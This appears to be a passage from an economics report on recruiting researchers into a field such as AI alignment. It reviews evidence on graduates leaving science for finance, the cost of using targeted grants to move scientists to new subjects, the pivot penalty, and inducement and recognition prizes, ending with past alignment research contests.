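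The loss to other industries was modest. They would have had about 3% more of STEM graduates' working time in 2019 if finance had kept its 1980 share. The early figures are estimates, because the survey that Marin and Vona use began recording degree subjects only in 2009. For earlier years, they assumed that graduates in each occupation and industry were as likely to have STEM degrees as they were in 2009 to 2019. The totals for finance include programmers at insurance companies as well as traders.

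An average for all graduates could hide larger losses among the best of them. Marin and Vona cite Célérier and Vallée's finding that the share of graduates from top French engineering schools working in finance rose from 2% in 1986 to 8% in 2011. In an earlier draft, Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) report that more top engineering graduates in Sweden also entered finance, but that the increase in those entering information technology was about ten times as large. The number entering manufacturing fell sharply over the same period. They suggest that the decline of manufacturing did more to move top engineers into finance than stronger competition from banks did.

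### Physicists on Wall Street

The most famous of these migrants are physicists. Much of what people know about them comes from memoirs such as *My Life as a Quant* (2004) by Emanuel Derman, a particle physicist who joined the investment bank Goldman Sachs in 1985. Physicists' training was useful because the standard formula for pricing options, published in 1973, comes from an equation closely related to the one that describes how heat spreads.

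The usual story is that physicists went to Wall Street after the physics job market collapsed around 1970, and again after 1993, when Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator under construction in Texas. According to Philippon and Reshef's figures, finance paid little more than other industries in the 1970s, so the physicists who moved in that decade were probably driven more by the shortage of physics jobs than by high salaries. By 1993 finance was starting to pay more, so physicists who lost their posts had a better-paid alternative.

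Marin and Vona's estimates suggest at most limited movement into finance in the 1970s. In 1980, ten years after the collapse, finance accounted for just 3.5% of the hours worked by people with postgraduate education in any STEM subject. But physicists were a small part of that group, so many of them could have moved without changing the total much.

More direct figures exist for MIT, where only 1.4% of physics majors in the classes of 2006 to 2008 took a first job in finance, but 9.5% worked in finance several years later. Marin and Vona cite a press estimate that about a fifth of new physics graduates accept jobs in finance, but call it anecdotal. A count that leaves out the many graduates who go on to a doctorate would produce a larger share.

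The MIT figures suggest that physicists tend to try something else before finance. Marin and Vona find a similar pattern among STEM graduates, who move into finance most between the ages of 35 and 45. They think one reason is that technical skills go out of date, which holds back older workers' pay in technical jobs. For physicists, the shortage of permanent research posts is another likely reason.

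### Which MIT graduates chose finance

Shu's study of MIT is the most detailed test of whether the people who would have made the most discoveries go into finance. Shu matched the grades of bachelor's graduates from the classes of 1994 to 2012 to American patent records up to March 2013. Of the 13,167 science and engineering majors in the classes of 1994 to 2008, 13.4% had at least one patent.

A student whose grade average was one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between an average student and one in the top sixth) was 28% more likely to become an inventor and had 40% more patents. Grades in the final year, when students take the most specialised courses, predicted patents best.

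Shu knew the first destinations of 1,411 science and engineering majors from the classes of 2006 to 2008, when finance was hiring heavily.

| First destination | Share of graduates | Change with a grade average one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate study in science or engineering | 46.4% | Up 19.7 percentage points |
| Job in a science or engineering industry | 19.0% | Down 7.6 percentage points |
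| Finance | 8.8% | Down 3.9 percentage points |

Students with higher grades were 44% less likely to take a first job in finance. The same was true of trading and other quantitative jobs, which might be expected to attract the best mathematicians. Higher grades also made a job in a science or engineering company about 40% less likely. Students with the best grades were choosing graduate school over either kind of job, so the results do not show that finance recruits worse scientists than technology companies do.

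These figures allow a rough estimate of how many potential inventors finance drew away. About 9 of every 100 science and engineering majors went into finance. If they had been as likely as their classmates to become inventors, about one of the 9 would have done so, compared with 13 of all 100 majors. The true loss was probably smaller, because the students who chose finance had lower grades. Fewer than 5% of those who began in science or engineering had switched to finance by 2014.

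Finance may cause part of the gap in grades, if students who hope to work at a bank put less effort into science. Mathematics and engineering majors who chose finance had admission scores only 0.17 standard deviations lower than those who stayed in science, but by the final year their grades were 0.63 standard deviations lower. They were also much more likely to belong to a fraternity or sorority (60% against 37%) and to play on a varsity sports team. They may have been preparing for jobs that reward social skills, or they may have been less interested in science from the start.

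The 2008 financial crisis helps separate these explanations because it suddenly made finance jobs scarce. Shu found no change among students already in their second or third year. But students in the class of 2012, who had just arrived, were about 3 percentage points more likely to major in science or engineering and 3.6 points less likely to major in management or economics than the class of 2008. The 3% to 4% of the class whose choice of major changed had below-average admission scores. Science and engineering majors in that class also earned better grades, with most of the improvement among the weakest students.

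This suggests that losing good prospects in finance pushed some students towards science, though few of them were the strongest. Murphy and his co-authors' model similarly predicts that when rent seeking becomes more rewarding, it first draws in people with the weakest attachment to other work, and the most able switch last. The crisis also brought a general recession, and recessions tend to move students into technical subjects whatever happens to finance. The result is also fragile, because Shu (2014) found no change of majors among the classes of 2010 to 2012 in an earlier draft, *Are the "Best and Brightest" Going into Finance?*

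To see whether MIT was unusual, Shu traced the careers of 462 people from 82 universities who ranked near the top of the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. About 8% took a first job in finance, and a quarter had some experience in it, including internships. The five highest scorers each year, known as Putnam Fellows, were 9.5 percentage points less likely than the others to start in finance and 20 points more likely to be doing research years later. But Harvard graduates were about 14 points more likely to start in finance than graduates of universities outside the five with the most top scorers.

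The Putnam results make it less likely that Shu's conclusion applies only to MIT, but they cover only the 462 of about 860 top performers whose careers Shu could trace. The main study covers one university and counts patents, which miss most discoveries in pure mathematics and theoretical physics. Its patent records end only five to seven years after the classes of 2006 to 2008 graduated. The students also chose their jobs before the recent surge in pay at quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to trade. If those firms now offer top mathematicians several times what they offered in 2008, Shu's estimates may understate how many they attract.

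### How recruiting shapes the choice

Finance attracts students through prestige and campus recruiting as well as pay. The sociologists Amy Binder, Daniel Davis and Nick Bloom (2016), in *Career Funneling*, interviewed 56 students and recent graduates of Harvard and Stanford. Most had arrived at university unsure what work they wanted to do. They soon learned which jobs their classmates admired, and campus recruiting by finance, consulting and technology companies did much to create that impression.

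Recruiting of this kind makes a job easy to find and apply for, and it gives undecided students a deadline and a respected next step. A research career usually offers none of these until much later. Interviews cannot show how many students would have chosen differently without the recruiters, because companies also recruit where students already want to work for them. But students' social circles do seem to matter. Shu cites earlier work by Marmaros and Sacerdote that found peer effects on career choice, and suggests that joining a fraternity or sports team might itself make a finance career more likely.

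A funder may therefore be able to copy part of finance's advantage over research cheaply. Paying students enough to turn down a bank costs money for every recruit, while giving them early contact with researchers and a simple way to apply costs much less. The interviews do not show how well this would work for a field that pays poorly, because all three industries that recruited so successfully also paid well.

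### Why first jobs last

A student's first choice matters more if it is hard to reverse. In *Careers in Finance*, more than 75% of people who started in finance were still there 20 years later. That figure is probably too high because the sample includes only people who were working in finance, manufacturing or high technology in 2018, and so leaves out anyone who had left finance for, say, teaching. Among MIT science and engineering majors who started in finance, 61% were still there six to eight years after graduating.

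People who start in finance may stay because of that first job, or because they already liked finance. *The Making of an Investment Banker* (Oyer, 2008) uses the stock market to separate these explanations. Banks hire more graduates when share prices are high, and a student's graduation year has little to do with how much that student likes banking.

Oyer found that Stanford business school graduates who started on Wall Street because of a strong market were much more likely to be working there later, and that starting there had a large and lasting effect on their earnings. If these graduates had preferred other work, most of them should have left within a few years, and classes that graduated in strong and weak markets should have ended up with similar shares in banking. Skills and contacts that are useful mainly in one industry would explain these results, since people lose the benefit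 of them by moving.

Business graduates differ from physicists, and many of those banks hired in good years would otherwise have gone into consulting or started companies. But the same reasoning should apply to scientists. A doctoral student who takes a trading job because no research post is open that year may not come back when one appears. A slump in research funding therefore does more harm than the loss of posts alone, particularly if it coincides with a boom elsewhere.

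### Trading firms and AI companies

When Shu's students graduated, finance was the most popular industry for MIT science and engineering majors who went straight to work, taking 8.8% of the graduates compared with 5.8% for computing. High technology has since become a stronger competitor. *Careers in Finance* finds that the premium for starting in asset management or investment banking was smaller for people who began work in 2006 than for those who began in 1990, especially relative to high technology. The share of newcomers entering finance has also fallen markedly since 1990, while high technology's share rose until 2000 and again after 2010.

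When the career premium in asset management and investment banking rose, more people entered that sector and fewer entered high technology. People seem to treat the two as alternatives. The study measures these premiums by what people went on to earn, so it assumes that newcomers could roughly foresee how their careers would turn out. Its data on individual careers stop in 2018, before most of the current boom in AI.

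Quantitative trading firms and AI companies now want many of the same people, with skills in mathematics, statistics and programming. These skills transfer in both directions, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek grew out of a quantitative hedge fund. An AI company that hires a trader takes nobody from science, but one that hires a new mathematics PhD does if that person would otherwise have become a university researcher rather than joined a trading firm.

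Joining an industry during a boom can also turn out badly. Hombert and Matray (2018), in *The Long-Term Consequences of the Tech Bubble on Skilled Workers' Earnings*, followed skilled French workers who started their careers in technology in the late 1990s, when it paid more than other industries. Fifteen years later, these workers earned 6% less than similar people who had started elsewhere. Students choosing between a trading firm and an AI company cannot know whether AI will follow the same course, and the salaries they are comparing may not last.

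## Paying established researchers to change subject

A funder who wants more people in a field soon can try to persuade working researchers to change subject, rather than wait for students to graduate. Funders usually do this with research grants that must be spent on a topic the funder chooses. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much grant money it takes to move medical researchers this way, and found that even small moves are expensive.

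### Calls for research on a narrow topic

NIH funds many projects that scientists propose themselves. It also issues calls for work on narrow topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, and sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for each. Myers's data run from 2002 to 2009, according to Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (2019).

Myers measured how far a call was from a scientist's own work by comparing the call's text with the scientist's past papers, using an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine developed to find related articles. The algorithm scores two documents on the terms they share and gives rare terms more weight. If both documents use a term equally often, a term found in one document in 10,000 adds roughly 100 times as much to the score as a term found in one in 100. A proposal need not follow a call's wording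 closely, so Myers used real applications to predict how far each scientist would have had to move.

Myers then estimated how scientists decided whether to apply. In simplified form:

chance of applying = a × money + b × similarity − c × expected rivals

If a call is one unit less similar to a scientist's past work, the money has to rise by b/a to make applying equally attractive. The number of rivals matters because generous calls attract more of them. Nobody recorded how many rivals each scientist expected, so Myers predicted the number from how similar everyone else's work was to the call.

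The paper's online appendix covers 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call. Scientists applied in about 11,000 of them, or 5.5 in every 10,000. In one version of the estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, while a one-standard-deviation increase in money raised it by 4.1. By these figures, a funder would have to raise the money by more than four standard deviations to offset a one-standard-deviation drop in similarity. When Myers left expected rivals out of the estimate, the estimated effect of money fell to 2.4 in 10,000.

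Nearly all the scientists who respond to a funding call already work close to its topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A call therefore works mainly by attracting scientists who need to change subject very little.

### The price of a small move

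Myers's 2018 working paper estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Myers later estimated in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* that a scientist would need about $4 million in expected funds to change direction by 30%. Expected funds are the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a one-in-five chance of a $2 million grant counts as $400,000. Every common NIH grant pays far less than $4 million, even before allowing for the risk of losing.

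A 30% change is smaller than it sounds. Dinerstein gives the example of a scientist who develops a vaccine against one virus and then switches to another virus, using the same research animal and approach. In the appendix, Myers starts from a real trial of a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in the same species would be a close next project, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses would be a more distant one. All of these projects are in virology, so we can learn little from the estimates about the cost of turning a virologist into a physicist, though it would presumably be much higher.

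Myers also reports that scientists often make changes of about 30%. Few of them can have been offered $4 million, so many must move for other reasons, such as an interesting result or a new collaborator. An average scientist would need the $4 million to move to a subject the funder chooses, which can be very different from the one that scientist already wants to study.

NIH's choice of topics could bias the estimate in either direction. NIH staff told Myers that they use calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, and scientists probably already find those subjects unattractive. If so, some of the $4 million pays scientists to accept an unpopular topic, rather than one far from their own work. But Congress also influences the topics, and it tends to favour diseases with active lobbies and good scientific prospects. Scientists may want to work on those anyway, which would make moving look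 cheaper than it is.

### Research money is not pay

The $4 million is research money that pays for staff, equipment and supplies, and little or none of it reaches the scientist as income. Myers's elasticity measures how far a scientist changes topic in return for more research money, so it is not a supply elasticity.

A funder gets more from a grant that draws a scientist to a new topic than an employer gets from a general raise. When government spending pushed up physicists' salaries in the 1980s, the raises to people already working bought no extra research. A scientist who changes topic for a $4 million grant spends most of it on studying the new topic. The funder loses only the difference between what the scientist achieves with the money and what a specialist would have achieved. If no specialists are free, that loss may be small.

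Equipment is one barrier to changing subject. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and a biologist who changes methods may have to replace several. The other barriers are knowledge that loses its value, a preference for familiar questions and the loss of an established reputation. Funders rarely pay directly to offset any of these. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories, because funders almost always expect papers in return.

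### How long the winners stayed

In a separate part of the study, Myers looked at what the winners did. Better scientists win more often, so Myers used a quirk of NIH's budgeting to find comparable losers. Panels of scientists judge proposals by scientific area, but each proposal then competes for funding from the institute responsible for the disease it addresses. Two equally good proposals can therefore get different results because one institute has more to spend that year, which is close to a natural experiment.

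Winners of targeted grants published more than similar applicants who lost, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. These grants typically last about four years, so the scientists seem to have stayed with the topic for roughly as long as they were funded. Dinerstein reports that many went back to their main interests when the award ended, and that the grants raised the number of publications by 16% to 24% without improving the quality of the journals they appeared in.

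A temporary move can still suit a funder. A vaccine programme, for example, may need more virologists for only five years. But a funder who hopes to build a lasting field cannot count the winners of one round of grants as permanent additions, because most of them will leave. The funder may have to renew the grants or create posts in the field to keep them.

Myers concludes in the published paper that the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants. The 2018 abstract was more cautious and described the costs and benefits of targeted and untargeted research as about equal. The appendix shows that, before applying, scientists who applied to calls had published about as many first- or last-author papers as those who applied to NIH's open competitions (17.3 against 17.5), but afterwards they published about 14% more. This comparison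 includes winners and losers and does not adjust for other differences, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison based on institutes' budgets.

### The pivot penalty

Researchers who change subject also risk doing less influential work. *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), by a team led by Dashun Wang and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, measures this risk across 25.8 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million American patents from 1985 to 2020.

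For papers, the team measured distance by counting how often a researcher's earlier papers and a new paper cited each journal, calculating how similar the two lists of counts were, and subtracting that similarity from 1. For example, if the earlier work cites journal A four times and journal B three times, a new paper that cites A three times and B four times has a similarity of (4×3 + 3×4) ÷ (5×5) = 0.96, where each 5 is the square root of 4² + 3². The distance is 0.04, a very small move. If the new paper instead cites B three times and a new journal C four times, the similarity is (3×3) ÷ 25 = 0.36 and the distance is 0.64. A paper that shares no journals with the earlier work has a distance of 1. For patents, the team used official technology classes instead of journals.

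Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* reports that 7.4% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of the most distant papers. Patents showed a similar decline. The pattern held in almost every field, at every career stage, and for both productive and unproductive researchers.

Some of this gap could exist because researchers who change subject differ from those who stay. They may move because their old work is going badly, in which case their next papers might have done poorly in any field. Comparing papers by the same researcher removes lasting differences in ability. On that comparison, Physics World reports, the closest work was 2.1% more likely to have a high impact and the most distant 1.8% less likely. These are probably percentage points, since the average is 5%. If so, the gap within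 one researcher's work is 3.9 points, compared with 5.2 across all papers, so about three-quarters of the penalty remains. But this comparison cannot rule out that researchers move at the moments when they have run out of ideas.

### The move to COVID-19

The pandemic gave scientists in many subjects a reason to move that was unrelated to how their own work was going. Of the scientists who wrote the 89,000 papers on COVID-19 in 2020, 67% had no relevant earlier research, according to *How Has Covid 19 Shaped Scientists and the Future of Science*, a summary of the Northwestern team's early results. Even those with relevant experience moved further than usual from their own subjects.

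The penalty persisted for COVID-19 papers, which had more impact than the average paper that year but less impact the further the scientists had moved from their earlier work. Weak researchers are an unlikely explanation, since the scientists most likely to move were senior and already highly productive. Haste may have contributed, because scientists wrote these papers within months of starting on the subject.

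Funders had little to do with the move into COVID-19 research. Grants in 2020 mostly supported scientists who were changing direction only slightly, and COVID-19 papers were less likely than others to acknowledge any funding, however far the scientists had moved from their earlier work. Scientists moved because the problem was urgent and prominent, and many had time while their laboratories were closed. This is probably the clearest recent case of a cause moving researchers faster than money did, though few causes attract researchers as strongly as a pandemic.

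### What citations miss

Citations may undervalue researchers' work in a field that is new to them. Newcomers lack the colleagues, conference invitations and former students that help insiders' papers get noticed, so their papers may attract fewer citations than equally good ones by insiders. Unfamiliar work can also take longer to find readers. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of an earlier version of the study commissioned by The Unjournal, praised its breadth and data but suggested that the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty. The reviewer also thought the study had not done enough to explore the benefits of moving.

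The reviewer also questioned whether journals are a good guide to what researchers were doing, given that journals' own preferences change. A biologist who starts citing a newly founded journal in the same subject will seem to have moved, while one who changes subject but keeps citing general journals such as *Nature* will seem to have moved less than they did. Errors like these would usually weaken the measured relationship between distance and impact, so they probably do not create the penalty.

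A more serious problem for a funder is that the chance of a highly cited paper is only part of a move's value. An ordinary paper on a neglected disease may do more good than a good paper on a crowded one. The COVID-19 papers show that changing subject can be worthwhile despite a penalty, because the subject was attracting so much attention.

### Mathematicians who moved away

Competition can also push researchers out of their subjects. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and many of them settled in the United States. They were concentrated in the subjects where Soviet mathematics was strongest, so some American specialists suddenly faced many new rivals while others faced hardly any. *Cognitive Mobility* (George Borjas and Kirk Doran, 2015) uses this as a natural experiment.

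The American mathematicians moved away from the fields that received the most émigrés, rather than towards them to learn from the newcomers. Borjas and Doran conclude that crowding outweighed whatever the Americans might have learned. Universities and journals did not create enough new posts and pages for everyone. In earlier work, Borjas and Doran found that publications fell among the Americans whose research overlapped most with the émigrés'.

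These mathematicians changed topic though no grant required it. Mathematicians need no laboratory, so they avoid one of the main obstacles biologists face when they change topic. A move may be easier still for someone with a secure reputation, such as a Fields Medal winner.

Funders who pay for newcomers should account for the same effect. If a programme brings 100 people into a small field and 20 existing researchers leave because posts and grants have become harder to win, it has added a net 80 researchers. The 20 who leave may be more experienced than the people who replace them.

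Established researchers can also keep others out. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, whom Myers cites, found that when a leading figure in a field died suddenly, scientists from neighbouring fields moved in. These scientists had apparently been interested already but had found it hard to compete. A funder may attract more newcomers by reserving some grants for people without a record in a field than by raising the value of every grant.

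### Whether bigger or longer grants change what researchers do

Some funders hope that more generous grants will encourage researchers to try new subjects of their own choosing. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested this by surveying professors at the 150 American universities that receive the most research funding. They offered each professor a hypothetical grant of random size and length and asked how it would change their work. The options included taking more risk, working faster, enlarging current projects and starting projects less related to current work.

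Larger grants made professors more likely to expand their existing work, and smaller grants made them more likely to explore something different. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure, which protects them if a risky project fails. Making a grant 15% to 30% larger or longer changed a professor's chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

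Myers and Tham also estimated how much money professors would give up for more time. They assumed that the value of a grant of A dollars over D years is proportional to A^0.8 × D^0.2, where the survey answers determined the exponents. At these values, a 1% larger grant is worth about as much as a 4% longer one. Holding the total value constant, the amount a professor would give up for one more year is roughly

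(0.2 ÷ 0.8) × A ÷ D

The formula gives $50,000 for a $1 million grant over five years, which is also the average Myers and Tham report. For the median grant in their population, $300,000 over three years, it gives only $25,000.

These are answers to hypothetical questions, and professors may not behave as they predict. But the survey avoids a problem with studies of real grants, where researchers choose which ones to apply for. Earlier research that Myers and Tham cite found that biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute change direction more often than comparable NIH grantees. The institute is a charity whose grants are larger, longer and less restrictive than NIH's, but it also picks researchers it considers exceptional, so it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the terms of the grant. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who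 applies more than what recipients then do.

An unrestricted grant is therefore a poor way to move people into a particular field. If it is large, most recipients will probably use it to do more of their existing work. A funder who wants researchers to change subject has to ask them to, and then either pay the price that Myers estimated or find people whose work is already close to the new subject.

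### Cheap and expensive moves

Researchers cost least to move when they can answer the new question with familiar methods. A virologist who tests vaccines in monkeys can test one against a different virus in the same laboratory with the same staff, and can judge which results are surprising. Even then, a funder that insists on the topic has to pay a lot, but the scientist loses little skill. Statisticians and programmers may be in a similar position when a new field's data and tools resemble those they already use.

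Learning a new method is harder, particularly if it requires new equipment. Moving to a subject with a different literature is harder still, because neither the researcher nor the students and postdocs in the laboratory know which questions are already settled. The pivot penalty is largest for these moves, and a four-year grant is least likely to be enough for them, since much of it is spent on learning.

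Wang told Physics World that researchers who change subject should anchor the new work in the conventions of either their old field or the new one. Universities could help by giving them protected time and funding to explore, or by pairing them with established scholars in the new field. Pairing costs little money but takes up senior researchers' time, which is also scarce in alignment research.

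Protected time might be cheaper than a targeted grant. Suppose a funder pays $200,000 to replace a professor's teaching and salary for a year spent learning a new subject. If one professor in four stays in the subject and would not have moved otherwise, the cost is $800,000 per added researcher. That is far less than the $4 million for a targeted grant, although it buys no research equipment or staff. The cost depends almost entirely on how many stay, and if only one in twenty does, it is also $4 million. Few funders offer grants for this purpose, so economists have had little chance to find out which figure is closer.

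## Prizes

A grant pays researchers before they do the work, while a prize pays only the winners, after the work is done. A funder offers an inducement prize in advance to whoever solves a stated problem, as the British government did in 1714 when it offered £20,000 for a way to measure longitude at sea. A recognition prize rewards work already done. The best known in mathematics is the Fields Medal, which goes every four years to a few mathematicians aged 40 or under.

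The money in an inducement prize can draw people to a problem directly. A recognition prize pays someone already in the field, so it has to attract others indirectly. Either kind can make a topic better known and suggest to other researchers that experts think it matters. Winners also gain a reputation they may value more than the money.

### Who would enter a $1 million contest

Suppose a foundation offers $1 million for a solution, and a researcher thinks six months' work would give a 2% chance of winning. The expected winnings are 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000. A researcher who could earn $100,000 a year elsewhere gives up $50,000 to enter, and would need a 5% chance of winning to break even. At 2%, only someone who could earn no more than $40,000 a year elsewhere would break even.

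Risk makes the contest less attractive still. Take someone with $50,000 to live on and the same risk aversion as in Philippon and Reshef's example of uncertain pay in finance. The certainty equivalent of entering is

1 ÷ (0.98 ÷ $50,000 + 0.02 ÷ $1,050,000) ≈ $50,970

so the chance of winning a million dollars is worth less than $1,000 to this person.

Entering still makes sense for some people. A specialist who has nearly solved the problem has a much better chance than 2%. Professors and students may lose no income by working on it, and a company can treat its entry as advertising. Established researchers from other fields usually have the most to lose and the least chance of winning, which is a problem for a funder who wants to recruit them.

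The odds of winning a real prize can be far worse than 2%. *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) reports that 616 teams entered the first round of a contest that promises $1 million to the first open-source AI system to score over 90% on a coding test. Even if one of them were certain to win, the average team's expected winnings would be about $1,600.

People enter prize contests even when they can expect to spend more than they win. Twenty-six teams competed for the $10 million X-Prize for suborbital spaceflight and together spent more than $100 million. That is roughly $4 million per team, against average expected winnings of $385,000. Some were probably overconfident, but others must have valued the publicity or the technology more than the prize money.

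### Money and medals for farm machinery

The best evidence on whether entrants want money or recognition comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held competitions for farm machinery at its annual shows. It announced a year ahead which types of machine could win prizes, and offered cash, medals or both. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) sorts 15,032 entries from 1839 to 1939 into twelve categories and measures how entries in each category changed when the prizes did.

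Doubling the prize money brought in about 7% more entrants, an elasticity of about 0.1. Applications to the NSF fellowship were eight to ten times as responsive to its stipend. One extra medal brought in 12% more entrants. Doubling the number of cash prizes at the same average value brought in 23% more, but making each prize larger did not increase entry. The typical cash prize was worth about a third of the price of one machine. Brunt and his co-authors conclude that inventors mainly wanted the Society's approval, which they could advertise to farmers.

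The Society might have been offering prizes for machines that inventors were already rushing to improve. To rule this out, the economists looked at 1856 to 1872, when the Society rotated its prizes between three groups of machines on a fixed schedule. Prizes still attracted entrants in those years. An extra medal was associated with 8% more patents in the category, and doubling the prize money with less than 1% more. Over the whole century, though, the economists found no statistically significant effect on patents. Inventors in the rotation years may also have held back inventions until their category's turn came.

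Prizes did not seem to make inventors change subject. Of the 454 people who entered at least twice during the rotation years, 95 switched to another category, but prizes had no measurable effect on who switched. Brunt and his co-authors regard this as good news, because it suggests that the extra inventions did not come at the expense of other types of machine. But it is discouraging for a funder trying to move specialists between subjects, because the extra entrants were probably newcomers or people who already worked on that type of machine.

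Medals do not always attract the best inventors. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes offered by the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, finds that inventors of commercially valuable items usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a patent and a prize. The Agricultural Society let inventors have both, which may explain why its medals were more attractive.

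Khan warns in *Inventing Prizes* that famous cases such as the longitude prize may mislead people about how well prizes work. John Harrison solved the longitude problem in the 1750s but waited until 1773 for part of the money, after a dispute over the conditions. Potential entrants have to consider the chance that the funder will not pay, as well as the chance of losing.

### Whether recognition prizes attract newcomers

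Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes awarded between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which its winner had published at least ten papers, for a total of 11,539 topics. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate for the previous ten years but were not linked to a prize.

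Ten years after the prize, the winning topics were attracting 37% more newcomers than the matched topics and had 47% more of their discipline's most cited scientists. Nearly half of the newcomers were publishing their first paper. Growth was fastest after prizes for recent work, and prize money made only a small difference. Among topics with NIH funding, that funding did not rise after the prize, so extra grants do not seem to explain the growth.

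Jin and his co-authors do not claim that the prizes caused this growth. Their matching accounts for topics that were already growing unusually fast, but juries know things that cannot be seen in past publication counts. If a jury honours a new laboratory technique that every specialist expects to spread, the topic would have grown without the prize. Topics grew more after prizes for recent work, which is consistent with this explanation but also with researchers treating such a prize as a sign of good opportunities. A comparison with the topics of runners-up would be more convincing.

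Some of these newcomers may already have been specialists in a neighbouring topic, because Jin and his co-authors count anyone who publishes on a topic for the first time.

Borjas and Doran compared Fields medallists with contenders who had similar early achievements, and found that the medallists published less after winning than the contenders did. According to The Week's *How winning awards can drag down productivity*, about half of the decline came from medallists exploring unfamiliar subjects, in which papers take longer to write. René Thom, for example, won for work in differential topology and later became better known for catastrophe theory.

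This fits the idea that a secure reputation makes moving easier, but the medallists chose their new subjects themselves. A funder interested in alignment research might do well to approach mathematicians who have just won a major prize, since they may already be considering a change.

### Prizes for alignment research

Several organisations have run contests for alignment research, mostly with fairly small prizes. The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, accepted any kind of alignment work. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, asked for ways to train an AI system to answer questions honestly when it knows the answer, a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). New York University announced the Inverse Scaling Prize the same year, for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The AI Alignment Awards were for work on how to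 stop AI systems from learning unintended goals and how to ensure people can shut them down.

| Contest | Money offered | Money paid | Entries | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round (2017) | $5,000 | $15,000 | Over 40 | 6 |
| ELK prize (2022) | $5,000 to $50,000 per winning proposal | $274,000 | 197 | 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions |
| Inverse Scaling Prize (2022) | $250,000 | About $55,000 | 99 | 11 |
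| AI Alignment Awards (2022–2023) | Up to $100,000 | At least $57,000 | 118 | 7 prizes and 5 honourable mentions |

Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano's *Announcement* explains that they tripled the prize money for the first round of the AI Alignment Prize because the entries were better and more numerous than they had expected. Entries fell from 40 in the first round to 37, 12 and 10 in the next three, according to organisers' figures on LessWrong, an online forum where much early discussion of alignment took place. LessWrong reports that the organisers blamed a lack of prestige and the time it took to run the contest. In the discussion under *Announcement: AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, one participant suggested that about 30 people had tried once and given up after seeing how polished the winning entries were.

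The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave out the most money, and spread it widely. It awarded $1,000 for honourable mentions and $5,000 to $20,000 for prizes. Holden Karnofsky, who could not win because he was on ARC's board, estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have earned him $15,000. If each entry took 25 hours, the average entrant earned about $56 an hour, so entering was reasonable even for someone with a modest chance of a large award. The farm machinery competitions also suggest that many small prizes attract more people than a few large ones.

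Alignment contests are harder to judge than plough contests. The Agricultural Society's engineers measured the force needed to pull each plough, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no equivalent test. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* warned that the rules were not fully precise and that ARC would award prizes at its own discretion. When ARC published an objection to one proposal, later entries had to answer it too, which gave newcomers some guidance on how researchers in the field think.

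The Inverse Scaling Prize had a clearer test, because its organisers could run each task on models of different sizes. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* offered a grand prize of $100,000 and $150,000 in smaller prizes, but *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* lists only third prizes, worth $5,000 each. The organisers' paper, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), analyses the 11 winning tasks, so the contest produced usable research for much less than its budget.

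Anyone could enter the AI Alignment Awards. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reports final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, and Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, gave $75,000 towards the contest on shutting down AI systems. The organisers said they had not designed the contests to attract established researchers. A critic replied that a judging panel with no senior machine-learning researcher would put them off.

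Some winners went on to work in the field. Sam Marks, a mathematician who won $20,000 from ARC, later joined Anthropic as an alignment researcher. Jacob Hilton, who won one ELK prize and shared another, later left OpenAI for ARC. But Hilton was already working in AI, and anyone who spends several days on ELK is probably already interested in alignment. Not counting ARC's time, the contest cost about $55,000 per added researcher if it brought in five people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, and $274,000 if it brought in one. As with the NSF fellowship, only a comparison of people who narrowly won with people who narrowly lost would show which estimate is closer.

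Larger prizes have been rare. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity funded by the founders of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its views on AI. FTX collapsed within two months. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, offered a bounty for examples of AI agents misbehaving and rewarded nine of 295 submissions. The larger sums have gone into grants. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and its partners have raised £27 million for alignment grants, and more than 800 applicants applied in the first round.

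### Offering leading mathematicians millions

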